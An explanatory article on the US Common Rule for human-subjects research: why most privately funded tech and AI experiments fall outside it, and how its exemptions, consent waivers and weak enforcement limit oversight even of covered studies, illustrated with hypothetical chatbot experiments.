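# The Common Rule and its gaps for privately funded technology and AI research

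## What the Common Rule is and which version applies

The Common Rule, formally the Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects, is the United States federal policy on the ethics of research on people. Federal agencies adopted it in 1991 and rewrote much of it in 2017. It applies to research that those agencies conduct, support or bring under it by regulation, so it does not cover most of the experiments that technology and AI companies fund themselves and run on their own users. Other studies are covered but do not have to meet most of its requirements, because they belong to an exempt category or because a review committee has allowed the researchers to proceed without asking for consent. These two gaps have different causes, so closing one would not close the other.

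Suppose a university team with a federal grant wants to test whether talking to a chatbot makes lonely people less lonely. The Common Rule generally requires the team to submit its plan to an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve covered research on people in advance, and to get informed consent from participants. The board checks that the team has kept the risks down, that the remaining risk is reasonable given what the study may achieve, that the team will protect people's privacy, and that it is choosing subjects fairly rather than just recruiting those who are easiest to pressure. Once the plan is approved, the team explains the study's purpose, procedures, risks and benefits to each person, who then decides whether to take part. *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists IRB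 oversight, informed consent and equitable selection as the rule's main protections.

When AmeriCorps, the national service agency, adopted the rule, it also explained in the Federal Register (2024) that researchers must give people a proper chance to consider whether to take part, which makes coercion or undue influence less likely. It added that an IRB can suspend or end an approved study if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

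### Where the rule came from

The rule grew out of scandals, above all the Tuskegee study. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to observe untreated syphilis in poor Black men in Alabama, while letting them believe they were getting medical care. The researchers planned to continue for six months but went on for forty years, long after penicillin became a known cure in the 1940s. They stopped only after a whistleblower, Peter Buxtun, leaked documents to the Associated Press in 1972. The activists butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid (2026) put the number of men in the study at 600 in *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards*.

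Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which set up a national commission on research ethics. In 1979 the commission wrote the Belmont Report, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still describes that report as a heavy influence on the whole American system. It sets out three principles:

- **Respect for persons** means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and giving extra protection to those who cannot fully do so. The duty to obtain informed consent comes from here.
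- **Beneficence** means avoiding harm and getting as much benefit as possible for the risk. This is what an IRB weighs when it reads a plan.
- **Justice** concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. Fair selection of subjects is its practical form.

In 1981, HHS and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised their existing regulations with the Belmont Report as background. In 1991, other agencies adopted the core of the HHS regulations, and that shared text is the Common Rule. (The number of agencies that joined HHS is 14 according to a 2011 government notice, in the copy hosted by Justia (2011), and 15 according to the Congressional Research Service.) The government itself ran the Tuskegee study, and the rules that followed covered research that the government conducted or funded.

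### Why so many agencies have the same text

A federal department can set conditions for the research it runs or funds, but not for another department's research. So each participating agency has put the same Common Rule text into its own chapter of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of agency rules. People usually cite the HHS copy, subpart A of 45 CFR part 46. The Department of Defense's copy is at 32 CFR part 219, and the National Science Foundation's is at 45 CFR part 690.

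Because agencies have their own copies of the rule, a study must follow the regulations of the agency that conducts or supports it, and the head of that agency makes the final decision on whether the rule covers a particular activity. If the National Science Foundation pays for the chatbot study, the team takes its questions there, not to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which administers the rule within HHS. The Central Intelligence Agency has no copy of its own but follows the rule under an executive order. The FDA is part of HHS but is not a Common Rule agency, and it has separate regulations for trials of drugs, medical devices and other products it oversees. Congress has told the FDA to bring its regulations into line with the Common Rule where the law allows. The FDA proposed a rule to do so in September 2022 but has not finalized it, according to the Congressional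 Research Service.

The HHS regulations add protections for particular groups to the shared text. Subpart B covers pregnant women, human fetuses and newborns. Subpart C covers prisoners and limits the kinds of research allowed on them. Subpart D covers children and generally requires researchers to get a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. Not all other agencies adopted these subparts. A statute requires the Department of Homeland Security to follow them.

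### The questions to ask of any study

Whether the rule protects a person depends on a series of questions. Their order matters because a "no" to any of the first three ends the inquiry.

1. **Is the study within the rule's reach?** This turns on the study's link to a federal agency, usually money. How risky the study is makes no difference.
2. **Is it research?** The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that compares two sign-up pages only to pick the better one can argue that it is doing something else.
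3. **Does it involve human subjects?** A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses or generates. Private information is identifiable if the researcher knows, or can readily ascertain, whose it is. Someone who studies old chat logs without ever meeting a user may therefore be doing human subjects research, but only if the logs can readily be traced to people.
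4. **Is it exempt?** Exempt research does involve human subjects, but it falls into a listed category and so escapes most of the requirements. Some of the categories cover secondary research, meaning research on information or specimens that somebody first collected for another purpose.
5. **If it is not exempt, what must the IRB find?** Much depends on whether the study carries only minimal risk: expected harm or discomfort no greater than that of daily life or of routine examinations and tests. Such a study can often go through a faster form of review.
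6. **May the IRB waive consent?** A waiver lets researchers go ahead without asking the subjects. The Congressional Research Service gives the main conditions as minimal risk, no adverse effect on the subjects' rights and welfare, and a study that would not be practicable otherwise.

Both gaps appear in this list of questions. A privately funded company experiment usually falls outside the rule at the first question, before anyone has considered how it affects people. A federally funded study of the same users might still be covered after the first three questions, but the answer to the fourth or sixth could let it proceed with little review or without consent.

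### Which version governs a study today

The 1991 text remained almost unchanged for about 25 years. According to the Congressional Research Service, pressure to revise it grew as medical researchers worked more with large health databases and stored specimens and less directly with patients. HHS asked for ideas in the 2011 notice, and the agencies made a formal proposal in 2015. They issued the final rule in January 2017 to "modernize, strengthen, and make more effective" the policy (*Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, Federal Register, 2017).

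The revised Common Rule was published in 2017, but most institutions did not have to comply until 2019. The agencies had originally set a date of January 19, 2018. Days before that date, they postponed the changes to July 19, after universities and industry associations had pressed for more time, as Kwon reported in *New Federal Policy for Human Research Subjects Delayed*. In June 2018, they moved the general compliance date again, to January 21, 2019. The revised text is called the 2018 Requirements.

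| What changed | Effect | Compliance date |
|---|---|---|
| New and wider exemptions | A new category for harmless behavioral tasks with adults; more room for secondary research | January 21, 2019 |
| Broad consent | People can agree in advance to future secondary research on their identifiable information or specimens | January 21, 2019 |
| Less continuing review | No routine yearly re-review for most minimal-risk studies, or for studies with only data analysis left | January 21, 2019 |
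| Consent forms | A short summary of the key facts comes first | January 21, 2019 |
| Single-IRB review | One IRB reviews a study that several US institutions run together | January 20, 2020 |

The first row matters most for research on technology. Teachers College's *CommonRule Updates*, a guide for researchers at Columbia University's school of education, lists solving puzzles under various noise conditions, playing an economic game, and performing cognitive tasks as examples of what the new behavioral category covers. An academic experiment in which adults do a short task with an AI system can closely resemble these. The last row has exceptions, but *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes single-IRB review as already the norm for most federally funded, nonexempt research in the United States.

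Under the 2018 Requirements, agencies must also reexamine what counts as "identifiable", within a year of the revision and every four years after that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators now question the definition because AI makes it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous data.

A covered study that starts today almost always falls under the 2018 Requirements. The exception is the Department of Justice, which the HHS list of agencies, last reviewed in January 2026, describes as a signatory to the old rule that "intends to become" a signatory to the new one. Studies that began before January 21, 2019 can stay under the old text, and enough of them remained in 2024 that HHS (2024) kept its regulations consistent with both versions.

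### The revision HHS is planning

HHS may revise the Common Rule again. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the rule among regulations to loosen in order to cut administrative costs. The department "is considering revising" subpart A, for example by clarifying terminology, widening exemptions for some low-risk research, and making trivial changes to a study plan easier to approve. The project is titled *Human Research Protections: Exemptions and Clarifying Provisions Related to Institutional Review Board Oversight* and has the tracking number RIN 0937-AA16.

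In its regulatory agenda, HHS says the present framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research", as quoted by Gill (2026) in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*. HHS argues that reviewers should spend their effort on high-risk studies. According to Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew-language article *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research*, HHS concedes in the same agenda entry that some studies would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. Blizovsky also asks what is missing from the rule's existing exemptions and its faster track for minimal-risk studies and minor changes, which HHS has yet to explain.

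None of the stated aims would extend the rule to company experiments that now fall outside it. But wider exemptions would enlarge the second gap by letting more federally supported studies, including studies of people who use AI, go ahead with little or no review.

Critics have mostly worried about the agenda entry's mention of clarifying "undue influence", the improper pressure or inducement that can make a person's agreement less than free. Gill expects HHS to loosen the idea for the benefit of private industry. Her headline about redefining informed consent goes further than what HHS has announced, but her worry is reasonable. The rule requires IRBs to watch for undue influence on vulnerable people but never defines the term, so a narrow definition could change how boards judge payments, or doctors who recruit their own patients. Butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid fear for prisoners, immigration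 detainees, children, Medicaid patients and people in nursing homes. Prisoners and children have their own protections in subparts C and D, and Blizovsky points out that a plan to change subpart A does not show that those are going away. The fear is better founded for Medicaid patients and nursing home residents, who have no subpart of their own and depend on the general text that HHS proposes to rewrite.

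As of October 5, 2026, HHS had not published the text of the new exemptions. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from the APLU, an association of public universities, listed the project at the "Proposed Rule Stage" on July 16, but that label describes the step an agency is working on and does not mean it has published a proposal. Gill was still waiting for one on September 20. In a related effort to speed up clinical trials, announced in June 2026, HHS also promised roundtables on IRB reform, with dates to follow.

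A proposal from HHS would settle only part of the matter, because sixteen departments and agencies issued the revised rule together in 2017. The APLU summary lists the new project under HHS and has no matching entry for the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense or any other agency it tracks. If HHS rewrites subpart A and the other agencies keep their current text, whether a study is exempt could depend on which agency paid for it.

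## Which studies the rule reaches, and why most company research falls outside

Funding also decides whether most studies come under the Common Rule. The scope clause, 45 CFR 46.101(a), covers research on human subjects "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation" by a federal department or agency, provided the agency has taken formal steps to apply the policy to that research. An agency conducts research when its own staff carry it out, as doctors at the Department of Veterans Affairs do. It supports research mainly by paying for it through a grant or contract. When an AI company's employees test a new chatbot on its users with the company's money, no agency is conducting or supporting the research.

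The 1991 text limited "otherwise subject to regulation" to activities that an agency had specific responsibility for regulating as research, as the FDA does when it sets requirements for testing new drugs. Research that an agency regulated only incidentally, in the way that wage and hour rules apply to everyone on a payroll, did not count. Without that definition, the phrase could be read much more broadly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices how technology companies treat consumers, and the Department of Labor enforces wage law in their offices. If any kind of regulation were enough, almost every company in the country would have to send its research on people to an IRB.

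The 2018 Requirements kept the phrase and dropped the definition. Companies still fell outside the rule, because an agency must apply the policy to the research in question. The FTC has never adopted the Common Rule. The Department of Labor joined in 2017, but only for research it conducts or supports, according to the final rule in the Federal Register. The FDA regulates research as research, but under its own regulations.

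### The statute behind the clause

The agencies could not simply have written a broader clause. In 2017 they acknowledged that they lack the statutory authority to apply the Common Rule directly to all research on people in the United States. They can, however, attach conditions to the funding they provide.

For HHS, the main source of that power is 42 U.S.C. 289(a), a section of the Public Health Service Act. The section covers each "entity which applies for a grant, contract, or cooperative agreement" under the Act for a project that involves biomedical or behavioral research on human subjects. The health secretary must require each applicant to give an assurance that it has set up an IRB. A company that doesn't apply for this funding has no such duty under the section. Most of the other agencies cite 5 U.S.C. 301, which lets department heads make rules for running their own departments.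 The Department of Defense cites only that statute.

The statute may nevertheless allow HHS to do more than it has. In *There Oughta Be a Law* (2020), the bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer italicizes the words "conducted at or supported by such entity" in the statute's description of the research an applicant's IRB must review. The "entity" is the applicant, not the government. Read literally, those words would require a university with a single HHS research grant to have its board review all the biomedical and behavioral research on its premises, whoever funded it. An AI company with an HHS grant to study a mental health chatbot would also need IRB review of its other behavioral research.

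HHS's regulations are narrower and require an assurance only for research that HHS conducts or supports. The broader reading is also open to dispute. When the agencies proposed a limited extension in 2015, a few commenters doubted that the Act authorized even that. Even if accepted, the broader reading would leave most of the gap for technology companies. It would cover only applicants for money under the Public Health Service Act, so a company whose only federal income was a defense contract would not be covered.

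### What an assurance covers

An institution accepts HHS's conditions by signing a Federalwide Assurance, a written promise to follow the rule in covered research. According to OHRP's *DCO Activity Data*, the assurance commits "the entire institution", including its officials, researchers and other employees, whenever the institution is engaged in HHS-supported research.

The promise binds everyone who works on a covered study, but it does not bring the institution's other research under the Common Rule, although people often assume it does. If a university's medical school has a federal grant, a privately funded chatbot experiment in the psychology department is still outside the rule under federal law. Similarly, a company's federal grant for one project does not extend the rule to its other work, such as A/B tests that randomly assign users to different versions of a product.

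The mistake is understandable, because for years most institutions voluntarily applied the rule to all their research, regardless of who paid for it. They did this by checking an optional box on the assurance form. Historically, between 74% and 90% of institutions checked it, according to figures Meyer cites. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *OHRP Generally Conducted Its Compliance Activities Independently* (2017) explains that OHRP's jurisdiction included research an institution had voluntarily brought under its assurance, so federal officials could investigate a study that had no federal funding.

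Most universities that left the box blank still required IRB review of privately funded studies under their own policies. A professor who ignores such a policy can get into serious trouble with the university, but OHRP can't bring a case because the professor has broken only the university's rule.

### The attempt to extend the rule

Proposals to cover privately funded research predate social media. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* recounts that President Clinton and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments argued for such coverage on moral grounds. The prevailing answer was that a universal rule would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, especially since most of the newly covered studies would be low-risk and more like surveys than clinical trials.

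In its 2011 notice, HHS suggested extending the rule to all research on people conducted by any US institution that received some funding for such research from a Common Rule agency. People often misread the assurance as already requiring this.

The formal proposal of 2015 was narrower. It covered only clinical trials, and only if they met three conditions:

- The institution received federal support for other, nonexempt research on human subjects.
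- The FDA did not already regulate the trial.
- The institution was in the United States.

However, the agencies defined "clinical trial" broadly, as any study that assigns people to an intervention to measure its effect on biomedical or "behavioral health-related" outcomes. A company that randomly gave lonely users one of two chatbots and measured their depression would probably have been running a clinical trial. It would have needed IRB approval if it also had a federal grant for nonexempt research on people, while a competitor without such a grant could have run the same trial with no review.

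About 70 comments addressed this part of the proposal, and a slim majority opposed it. Universities and medical centers mostly objected, while professional associations and advocacy groups mostly approved. The objectors said that institutions likely to run clinical trials already reviewed them, so the change would add paperwork and little protection. They also complained that the definition would catch student projects and routine quality improvement, and that a study's status could change whenever its institution gained or lost a grant. Some feared that small organizations would turn down federal money to escape the rule. Others thought the real gap was institutions with no federal funding, which the proposal missed and only Congress could address.

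The agencies dropped the extension in the 2017 final rule. They still thought more consistent standards were desirable, but they accepted that the proposal was confusing and would cover many harmless studies, although it was meant to catch the riskiest ones. They considered limiting it to trials with more than minimal risk, but somebody would first have had to judge the risk of every trial, including the many that would turn out not to be covered.

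They also announced that they would remove the box from the assurance form, arguing that a voluntary extension would not make protections more consistent. This is a strange argument, given how many institutions had volunteered. During the comment period, one research institution had warned that removing the option would make the federal standards less uniform, because state law would take over in places such as Virginia. The effort was originally meant to cover more privately funded research, but this change would remove the main way the federal rule had covered any.

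### One chatbot study under four arrangements

Suppose researchers want to know whether a warmer chatbot makes lonely people less lonely. They randomly assign users to a warm or neutral version for a month, save the conversations, and send everyone a questionnaire at the end. The users' experience can be the same under each of the following arrangements.

The Common Rule does not apply when a company both pays for a study and runs it. This is true even if the company publishes the results in a scientific journal, some of the users are suicidal, or the company has a federal contract for unrelated work.

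When a federal grant pays for a study, the institutions "engaged" in the research must comply with the rule. Under OHRP's 2008 guidance, an institution is generally engaged when its employees or agents, for the study, obtain data by intervening or interacting with subjects, obtain identifiable private information about them, or obtain their informed consent. An institution that receives the HHS award directly is engaged even if another organization does all the work with subjects.

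If the National Institutes of Health gives a university the grant and the university hires the AI company to run the chatbot, both are engaged in the research. The company needs an assurance and an IRB's approval for this study, though not for its other experiments. Under the guidance, the company would not be engaged if it only hosted the questionnaire as a routine commercial service, did not administer the intervention being tested, and did not earn authorship for its work.

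**The company pays, and university staff help to design the study.** Advising on the questions or the statistics does not by itself make the university engaged. Neither does writing up the results, which the guidance specifically mentions. If a professor interviews the users or reads conversations with their names attached, the university is engaged, and under its own policy the professor will usually have to go to its IRB. The Common Rule would still not apply by law, because the study has no federal link, unless the university had extended its assurance to private research. It would also apply if a federal grant paid for the professor's hours on the project, since an agency would then be supporting the study.

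**The company pays, and university staff receive only de-identified results.** The university is not engaged in the research, because its staff neither interact with the users nor learn who they are. Its IRB may conclude that it has nothing to review. The company does interact with the users, but the rule does not apply to it. So academics and a company can divide a study between them in a way that requires no board to review the intervention beforehand. Meyer cites the collaboration between Cornell and Facebook on users' emotions as an example.

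### Other law that reaches a company

The FDA's separate rules on consent and IRB review, at 21 CFR parts 50 and 56, apply regardless of who funds the trial. A company that tests a chatbot as a treatment for depression may be investigating a medical device, and would then generally need IRB review and informed consent.

Whether the FDA's rules apply depends largely on the product's intended use. Federal law does not count software as a medical device if it is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. Because loneliness is not a disease, a company that offers its chatbot as a companion may fall outside the FDA's rules even if many of its users are depressed. The same is true of most general-purpose assistants.

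**State research laws.** These vary a great deal in what they count as research.

| State | What the law covers | What that means for a company's chatbot experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | All research on human subjects, which must follow the federal regulations whoever funds it | Potentially covered, if it meets the federal definitions |
| Virginia | Systematic investigations on people meant to produce general knowledge, including those by private organizations | Potentially covered, unless it fits a federal exemption |
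| New York | Medical or psychological research that involves an intervention "upon the body of the subject" | Probably not covered if users only read and type |
| California | Medical experiments, such as those that use a drug or device on a person or damage tissue | Not covered unless it amounts to a medical experiment |

Virginia's and New York's human-research laws exempt studies that are already subject to federal human-subject rules. They are meant for studies that the Common Rule does not cover, but New York's law refers to the subject's body, which makes it a poor fit for experiments on a screen.

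Maryland's law has caused the most argument. In 2014 the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry wrote to the state's attorney general, Doug Gansler, arguing that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid had broken it by experimenting on their users. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to UM Carey Law's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?*. Grimmelmann's *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015) argues that scientific experiments on users without consent or institutional oversight raise serious legal and ethical concerns.

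The technology blog Techdirt called his interpretation "stretched". Its article *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* warns that basic experiments and product changes would suddenly put companies in all sorts of industries at risk of breaking the law. That is a good reason for a legislature to narrow the law, but a weaker reason to think the law does not already apply. Companies have a better defense in the federal definitions that Maryland borrows. Maryland removes the funding condition, but a test meant only to improve a product may still not count as research, and the exemptions and waivers of consent still apply. It is also unclear how far one state's law can govern an experiment that a company in another state runs on users everywhere.

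Under consumer protection law, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices whether or not anyone calls them research. Deception includes leaving out information that would matter to a reasonable consumer. MediaPost reported that Grimmelmann and Henry used this standard in a letter to the FTC, arguing that undisclosed research would matter to a reasonable consumer deciding whether to use a service. States have similar laws.

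The FTC Act is the law most likely to reach an ordinary company experiment, but it requires the least. A company may be able to avoid a charge of deception by disclosing its research clearly, without asking anyone's permission for a particular study. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A secret experiment that slightly manipulates people's moods might not meet that test. The FTC also normally acts after the fact, whereas an IRB can stop a study before anyone is enrolled.

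### How often OHRP opens a case

OHRP can require an institution to correct its practices, restrict or suspend its research, or recommend that the government bar it from federal research funds. But it seldom opens a formal investigation, even into research that the Common Rule covers, and it handles most allegations in other ways, such as contacting the institution directly. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that OHRP conducted 60 compliance evaluations in response to allegations in 2000, but averaged five a year from 2011 through 2015. OHRP told the inspector general that it had chosen to open fewer cases to make better use of limited resources and concentrate on broad policy issues.

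OHRP also concluded that it lacked jurisdiction to investigate a growing share of the allegations it received, from 10% in 2006 to 54% in 2015. According to Meyer, OHRP closed 15 evaluations in 2016, but only one each in 2017 and 2018, and two in 2019 by the time she was writing.

Routine inspections are also rare. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), by Congress's audit office, GAO, counted about 2,300 IRBs in the United States and found that one HHS agency aimed to make only three or four routine inspections a year. That agency was evidently OHRP, because the FDA averaged about 133 IRB inspections a year between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, according to RAPS's *GAO calls for better FDA oversight of IRBs*.

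A serious case can take up much of the office's time. After a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute died by suicide, OHRP found problems across the institute and halted all HHS-funded clinical research there. The former head of OHRP's compliance division said in an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society that the case had taken up 60% to 70% of her team's time.

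OHRP now has fewer people to do this work. In June 2025 the advocacy group Public Citizen said OHRP had about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength. That spring the administration also disbanded SACHRP, the committee that advised the health secretary on protecting research subjects. HHS lists ten letters from 2025 that set out OHRP's findings, the last dated May 16. Nine went to universities, hospitals and research institutes, and one went to a company, the research contractor Westat.

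Complaints have meanwhile gone up. In the first quarter of fiscal year 2025, OHRP received 25 complaints about research on human subjects and had ten active cases. In the same quarter of fiscal 2026, it received 47 complaints and had three active cases, including any still open from earlier quarters.

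## What the rule would require of an AI study it covered

If a federal grant pays for an AI study, the Common Rule applies, but it may require very little. The study may not meet the rule's definition of research, or it may have no human subjects. Even if it is research with human subjects, it may be exempt, or an IRB may let it go ahead without the subjects' consent.

### Is product testing research?

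The definition of research in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) expressly includes testing and evaluation, and an A/B test is clearly systematic. The argument that an A/B test isn't research depends on the requirement that research be "designed" to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that compares two chatbot greetings wants to know which one to use and may not care whether the result holds for other products, so anything it learns about people in general would be a by-product.

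The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which follows the Common Rule, has accepted this kind of argument for its own work, even when a project is randomized and published. *Maintaining Implementation through Dynamic Adaptations (MIDAS)* is the published protocol of a VA trial that randomly assigns groups to different strategies for getting proven treatments into use. VA offices classified the trial as non-research because its purpose was to improve the VA's own care, not to advance a scientific discipline.

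The rule has no general exclusion for quality improvement work. In 2015 the agencies proposed to declare some quality improvement activities "not research", but they dropped this from the final text, according to the excerpts from the 2017 preamble that HHS has posted. The final text excludes only public health surveillance, criminal justice work, national security operations, and scholarship and journalism about particular people.

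SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) considers the same argument for people who collect data only to train or validate an algorithm. The committee accepts the argument if they will use the algorithm only on the original dataset. If they plan to use it on a wider community or on data not yet collected, the committee compares the work to developing a diagnostic test and wants the same degree of oversight.

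Almost every commercial AI model is meant for use beyond its original data, so on this view much AI development is research. The reasoning fits A/B tests less well, because it would count even a test of button colors as research if the company planned to apply the result to later users. SACHRP's advice also never bound the agencies. A university team with a federal grant can seldom argue that it is only testing a product, because research grants normally pay for findings that other people can use.

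Institutions spend a lot of time on these decisions. Molly Klote, who ran OHRP for six months until the administration dismissed her in July 2025, called them a "huge administrative headache" (Defino, 2025, *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule*). She was adapting a VA online tool that guides researchers through the questions, but the work stopped when she left.

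### Who is a human subject?

Interventions include manipulating someone's environment for research purposes, so users are human subjects if a researcher changes a chatbot's personality to see what they will do. This is true even if the researcher doesn't know who they are and they appear in the data only as random numbers.

Researchers who contact nobody may still have human subjects if they use identifiable private information. Information is private if it concerns behavior that the person could reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public.

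AI researchers rely heavily on public posts and de-identified logs, but the rule usually doesn't count the people who wrote them as human subjects. People who post on an open forum can't reasonably expect privacy. Those who confide in a chatbot perhaps can, but they are not human subjects of a university's study if the company removes everything that readily identifies them before sharing the logs. Deleting a column of names is not enough, because people mention their employers, illnesses and relatives in the conversations themselves.

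Better re-identification software does not automatically make a study's data identifiable under the rule. In the 2017 preamble, the agencies explained that the existence of a technique that could identify the people in a dataset does not make the information identifiable until the researchers apply it.

There is also a dispute about the word "about" in the definition of a human subject, which covers a person "about whom" a researcher obtains information. If a team scrapes photographs of faces from websites to learn what faces look like in general, one could argue that the photographs aren't about the people in them, because the team has no interest in any particular person. SACHRP rejected this reading because it did not think the drafters had intended such a test and saw no good reason to make institutions apply one. In an earlier version of its advice, which HHS posted in July 2022, SACHRP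 concluded more bluntly that people whose identifiable private information goes into AI research should count as human subjects. The dispute may not matter much for scraped photographs, because material on the open web is often excluded as public.

### Which studies are exempt?

Research on human subjects is exempt if everything it does with them falls within one or more of eight categories.

| Category | What it covers | An AI study that might fit |
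|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal educational practices in ordinary educational settings | Comparing two established ways of teaching with an AI tutor |
| 2 | Educational tests, surveys, interviews and observation of public behavior | Asking adults how often they use a chatbot |
| 3 | Benign behavioral interventions with adults who agree beforehand | Giving volunteers an hour of puzzles, with or without AI help |
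| 4 | Secondary research for which the rule does not require consent | Analyzing chat logs and recording no identifiers |
| 5 | Federal studies of public benefit or service programs | Testing an AI help line for people who claim benefits |
| 6 | Taste tests and food quality studies | None likely |
| 7 | Storing identifiable data or specimens under broad consent | Keeping named chat logs for future research |
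| 8 | Secondary research within the scope of that broad consent | Studying those named logs |

Categories 7 and 8 always require limited IRB review, and categories 2 and 3 require it if researchers record sensitive answers with names attached. This review is mainly about privacy and confidentiality, except in category 7, where the board mostly checks the broad consent. Klote told Defino she doubted limited review worked, though she had no data. The rule does not require anyone to document why a study is exempt.

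**Category 3** was new in the 2018 Requirements. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect on subjects. The researcher must also have no reason to think subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing. The agencies gave Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and the Stanford Prison Experiment as examples that would obviously not qualify.

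Subjects must agree in advance to both the intervention and the collection of information. This agreement can be much simpler than informed consent. Under SACHRP's 2017 advice on the category, posted by HHS, choosing to complete a computer task can be enough if people know it is collecting research data. Researchers may mislead subjects about the study's purpose only if they first tell subjects that they will be misled or kept unaware, and the subjects agree to take part.

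SACHRP took "brief" to mean from a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day, although researchers may collect data for longer. In one of its examples, staff play music every night for two weeks in the rooms of nursing home patients who have agreed to it. SACHRP considered the music benign but the study not exempt, because two weeks is not brief. It also would not exempt a study using a simulated dating app in which every student is rejected, because many would feel humiliated.

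Category 4 matters most for AI. It exempts secondary research on identifiable private information that is publicly available, even if researchers have to register or pay a fee to get it. The agencies reasoned that IRB review would not reduce the risk of using such material. The category also exempts research in which investigators see identifiable information but record it so that nobody can readily tell whose it is, provided they do not contact or re-identify the people. Its other parts cover health data already subject to federal medical privacy rules, and certain government data.

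Until the 2018 Requirements, the data had to exist before the researchers proposed the study. Now a team can get an exemption for logs that a company will collect next year, as long as the company is collecting them for a purpose other than the study. SACHRP thought this exemption could cover much AI research.

### What must the IRB find?

If no exemption fits, an IRB must review the study and weigh its risks to subjects against its benefits and the importance of the knowledge it may produce.

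Much then depends on whether the study is minimal risk, meaning that its expected harms are no more likely or severe than those of daily life or routine tests. The agencies had proposed a list of minimal-risk activities to accompany this definition, but left it out of the 2017 rule.

An IRB can waive consent under 46.116(f) if it finds and documents five things:

1. The study carries no more than minimal risk.
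2. The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
3. If they are using identifiable private information or specimens, they could not practicably use them in a non-identifiable form.
4. The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
5. The researchers will give subjects further relevant information afterward, whenever that is appropriate.

An IRB cannot waive consent for someone who has already refused broad consent to storing or reusing their identifiable data.

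For AI studies of existing data, SACHRP expected these conditions to be easy to meet. It thought boards would probably consider such research minimal risk, because the collection and use of data has become part of everyday life. Uncomfortably, this reasoning makes the risks of research on people's data appear more ordinary as companies collect more of it.

The rule also limits which harms a board should weigh. Under 46.111(a)(2), the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. If a study tested which chatbot personality makes lonely people talk longest, the board should not count the harm that could follow if companies used the finding on millions of others. One argument for this limit is that board members are poorly placed to predict social change, and without the limit they could block research because they disliked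 its political implications.

But the importance of the knowledge still counts in a study's favor. SACHRP objected to this imbalance because the most important harms of AI research fall on groups, for example when a system profiles people or reinforces an existing bias. It expected most IRBs to read the instruction as barring them from considering those harms. Consent forms have the same imbalance, since they must describe benefits "to the subject or to others" but risks only to the subject.

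### An experiment on 400,000 users

Suppose a university and an AI company use a federal grant to compare two chatbot personalities. For four weeks, they split 400,000 adult users evenly between the usual personality and a new one, without telling the users. The new personality raises each user's chance of serious distress by 1 in 20,000, which means about 10 extra cases among the 200,000 people assigned to the new one.

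The users are human subjects because the researchers are manipulating their environment. Category 3 does not apply, since the users have not agreed, four weeks is not brief, and a personality that can cause serious distress is not harmless. Category 4 does not apply either because the researchers are creating the data for this study. So the study needs IRB approval.

A chance of 1 in 20,000 is 0.005%, and a board could reasonably decide that daily life involves risks of that size. The definition of minimal risk doesn't include the total harm across all subjects. If only 200 people got the new personality, each would face the same risk, but the chance that the study harmed anyone would be only about 1 in 100. A board that looks only at the risk to each person has to treat the two studies alike.

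A board worried about the 10 people could still decide that serious distress is too severe to be minimal risk, however unlikely, because the definition of minimal risk covers the magnitude of harm as well as its probability. It could ask why the researchers need so many users, since they must not expose subjects to unnecessary risk. It could also require them to monitor the data for safety, but that might not reveal the problem. If 1 in 1,000 users would suffer serious distress in any four weeks anyway, the researchers would expect about 200 cases in one group and 210 in the other, and chance alone often produces a gap that large.

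If the board finds minimal risk, the waiver will probably depend on whether the researchers could practicably ask for consent. Cost is a weak argument, because a company can show a consent screen to 400,000 people almost as easily as to 400. The researchers have a better argument if users would behave differently once they knew about the experiment, or if those who agreed would not be typical users. But the team could tell users that it was comparing chatbot styles without revealing which one they had. The board could approve this as an alteration of consent, which has the same five conditions as a waiver. The agencies declined to define "practicably" in 2017, so two boards could reach opposite decisions.

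A careful board that knew about the 1 in 20,000 figure would probably refuse to waive consent entirely. But researchers seldom have such a figure before they run a study, and a board that heard only that the new personality was a little more playful might well approve the waiver.

**If the researchers only analyzed stored logs,** the requirements would be different. Suppose the company had changed the personality for its own business reasons, and the university asked for the logs afterward. If the researchers couldn't readily tell who the users were, the study would have no human subjects. If they saw identifiable logs but recorded no identifiers, it would be exempt under category 4. If they kept the names, they would need IRB review but, by SACHRP's reasoning, would probably get a waiver. In each case, the new personality would have distressed the same 10 people, but no IRB would have considered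 the change.

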